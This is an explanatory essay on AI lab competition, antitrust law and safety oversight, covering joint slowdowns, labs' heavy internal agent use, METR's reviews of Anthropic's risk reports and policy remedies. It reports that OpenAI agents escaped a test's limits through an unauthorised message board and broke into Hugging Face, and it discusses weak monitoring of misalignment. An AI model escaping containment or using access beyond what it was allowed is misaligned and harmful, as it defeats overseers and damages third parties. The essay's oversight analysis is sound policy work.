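Each lab earns more by hurrying, whatever its rival does. Both therefore hurry and earn $8 billion each, although each would earn $10 billion if both delayed. Felstead (2025) warns of such a race to the bottom in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, and argues that joint testing and information sharing could reduce the danger, but that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter labs from trying them.

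A lab with no rivals would not face competitive pressure to neglect safety, which is a serious argument for concentration. But it would also have less commercial incentive to prevent accidents, because its customers would have nowhere else to go after one.

In July 2026, senior employees of several labs signed a statement that acknowledged a similar "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

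On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California on behalf of subscribers nationwide.

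The plaintiffs argue that an agreement between rivals to progress more slowly makes subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, and they accept that labs may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

The plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and several executives publicly supporting the same idea may not amount to one. But if a court finds an agreement, safety could be a weak defence. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from an association of engineers, which said that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. The court said that such arguments should be made to Congress.

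Amodei had anticipated the legal problem. His essay asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the labs did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

Antitrust specialists seem to prefer a more modest solution. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published *AI & Antitrust*, in which most members of an expert panel opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. In the Chamber's *The Prompt*, several panel members also asked the agencies to restore "safe harbors", which describe cooperation that the agencies would not normally challenge. The Mercatus Center, a free-market American research centre, has asked for clearer guidance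 on several kinds of AI collaboration, including joint safety testing.

Antitrust guidance would help most with sharing information. If one lab discovers how criminals get around its filters and warns another, both products become safer and the labs still compete. But if the two agree not to release anything before March, customers have to wait for both products. The warning is much easier to defend under antitrust law, but it does little to reduce the pressure on labs to release quickly.

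A lab can lawfully slow down alone, though this may achieve little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Their estimate depends on uncertain assumptions about AI progress, but it helps explain why supporters of a slowdown want several labs to take part.

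### The labs as extreme users of AI

AI labs use their own products far more intensively than almost any other company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026 the company's median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. In total, OpenAI's research agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. This ratio does not measure how much useful work the agents did.

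By November, the median had reached $2,400 a day, according to OpenAI's follow-up report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. That is about $50,000 a month, assuming 21 working days. The top 1% of firms in Ramp's payment records spent only $10,200 per employee in October. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because researchers use more AI than other staff and OpenAI pays less than the list price to run its own models.

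OpenAI's agents are also doing more by themselves. In October, they completed without help an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate was 79% at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that delivers models to users. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and decide whether to release a model.

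A lab can therefore benefit from a model it never sells. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers an internal model called Model 2, which the company has no plans to release. A law that required safety tests only before public release would not apply to Model 2, even if that model helped build the next one.

How much AI speeds up the labs' progress is uncertain. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks, which have easily checked answers, about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how METR analyses the tests.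 It falls to 1.4 times when models from other labs are included.

Even a moderate acceleration would leave less time for oversight. Suppose a lab produces a new internal model every six months, and an outside review takes three. The findings then apply to the lab's newest model for three months. If the lab starts producing a model every three months, each review is out of date on the day it is finished.

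Restrictions on a single model may also do less than expected. In August, OpenAI found early signs that its Astra model might have dangerous hacking abilities, so it limited work on the model to more secure systems. Over the following week, the computing power used for one kind of training fell by 59.2% for Astra-class models but rose by 17.2% for others, which offset about 85% of the fall. The restriction may still have reduced the danger from Astra, but it hardly reduced the total amount of this kind of training.

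### What outside review achieves

METR's reviews of Anthropic show that outsiders can find weaknesses that a lab's public statements do not reveal. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the company's February 2026 claim that automated research posed a very low risk of catastrophe. METR did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported this claim. In May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the report's public version.

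In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's judgment, in its August report, that misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Misalignment means that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. The METR reviewers thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

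The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. However, they worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company had the right to veto or redact their review, though it did neither.

METR got much more access for its study of research speed. Over 11 weeks, its staff saw test scores for unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees, though they did not try the models themselves. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

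Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of how public and private accounts can differ. Anthropic's public report said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the figure just below two and said the true figure was plausibly higher.

A British parliamentary committee then asked for the full METR report. White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf in a December 4 letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, because the withheld information could help other developers move faster. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day in a letter with the same title and asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

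Competition gives labs a reason to hide evidence as well as to hurry. They would have much less reason to hide it from officials if they could disclose it confidentially and the officials could keep it secure.

Amodei has promised outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies. More importantly, Anthropic can withdraw METR's access, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. METR also has no power to order a lab to stop training a model, though it can publish a warning.

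### Who checks the agents at other firms?

At most firms that use agents heavily, the employee who starts an agent probably also checks it. Checking becomes harder as the number of agents grows. If a firm used agents as much as OpenAI's researchers did in August, its agents would run for a combined total of about 25 hours per employee in each eight-hour day. An employee who spent two hours a day checking them would have about five minutes for each hour of agent work.

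Agents still need this attention. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Software can watch for some problems, but even a leading lab can miss them. In July, OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unauthorised message board, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data.

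Laggard firms under pressure to catch up might adopt AI agents with weaker checks, for example by skipping a security review. But firms that adopt later may also get safer products and learn from others' mistakes. There is little direct evidence either way, because the main official surveys measure whether firms use AI, not who checks its work. One warning sign is that McElheran and colleagues found a loss of good management practices at older American factories using AI.

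### When many firms use the same model

Firms that use the same AI model can make the same mistakes. Suppose three employers use AI to screen job applications, and each system wrongly rejects 10% of good candidates. If the mistakes are independent, only one good candidate in 1,000 is rejected by all three. If all three employers use the same model in the same way, that could rise to one in ten.

Each firm has a good reason to choose the most accurate system available, but Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed mathematically in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that firms can make worse decisions collectively when they all choose it than when they use different systems.

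Firms that buy models from different labs may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Test questions are simpler than a firm's real decisions, so the study does not measure how often businesses fail together.

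Using different suppliers offers better protection against an outage or a faulty update. In July 2024, a bad update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. That failure did not involve AI, but a faulty update to a popular AI agent could spread similarly. But when firms share a model, the lab can correct a flaw for all of them at once.

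### What different remedies would change

Some remedies for market power could make AI less safe, and some safety measures could protect the largest labs from competition.

| Remedy | Main benefit | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety duties for the largest developers | Officials learn more about serious risks | Compliance costs could discourage new labs |
| Antitrust guidance or a waiver for safety work | Labs can warn each other about dangers | Labs could use safety talks to limit competition |
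| Review of mergers and partnerships | Customers keep more independent suppliers | More labs remain in the race |
| Interoperability, so that products from different suppliers work together | Customers can leave an unsafe or expensive supplier | Labs may feel more pressure to release quickly |
| Wider access to the strongest models | Small firms and outside researchers get better tools | Criminals may get them too |
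| Official data on AI use | Governments can see which industries depend on one lab | Firms have more forms to fill in |

Oversight has advanced furthest on safety. The EU, California and New York have all passed laws that place special safety duties on developers of the most powerful models, but the laws differ in how they treat models that a lab uses only internally.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Models used only inside a lab |
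|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained enforcement powers in August 2026 | Most duties depend on the developer putting a model on the EU market |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers must address catastrophic risks from internal use and send summaries of their assessments to the state |
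| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | Largely follows California's approach |

California's law imposes its full duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which limits the burden on start-ups. But it leaves developers to write much of their own safety framework. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a complaint from the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic's compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic also shared a draft federal bill with Congress that would override significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz judges the draft stronger in some ways than a rival bill and weaker in others.

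An antitrust waiver would be harder to abuse if it covered only named subjects, such as newly discovered weaknesses, and excluded prices and customers. A government official could also attend the labs' meetings. Letting labs agree on release dates as well would do more to slow the race between them, but it would also allow them to limit what they sell. Rules that impose the same delay on every lab could slow the race without leaving the decision to the companies.

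Merger review involves a trade-off. Suppose a large cloud company wants to buy a struggling lab. If regulators block the deal, customers keep an independent supplier, but the lab may cut its safety staff first to save money. If they approve it, there is one fewer competitor in the race, and the cloud company gains control of another model. Regulators could approve the deal on condition that the lab keeps its safety commitments and that other developers can still rent computing power on fair terms.

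Interoperability would let a bank move an agent's instructions, records and permissions to another lab's model. If someone found a serious flaw in the first model, the bank could switch without rebuilding its systems. But a common format could help attackers, because a method that worked against one agent might work against many. Labs would need to test the shared parts especially carefully.

Wider access helps safety most when it includes independent researchers, who can look for faults a lab has missed. The danger is greatest when a model can help people attack computer systems or make biological weapons. If labs set security conditions for access to such models, governments could help small organisations pay to meet them.

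Better official data would have the fewest drawbacks. Business surveys could record which lab a firm depends on, what would stop if that lab's models failed, and who checks the firm's agents. If the surveys showed that most hospitals in a region used the same model to schedule operations, a health regulator could require a backup before the model failed. OpenAI supports legally requiring labs to publicly track their progress towards AI that can improve itself. This requirement would be more useful if officials could also see the evidence behind the published figures.
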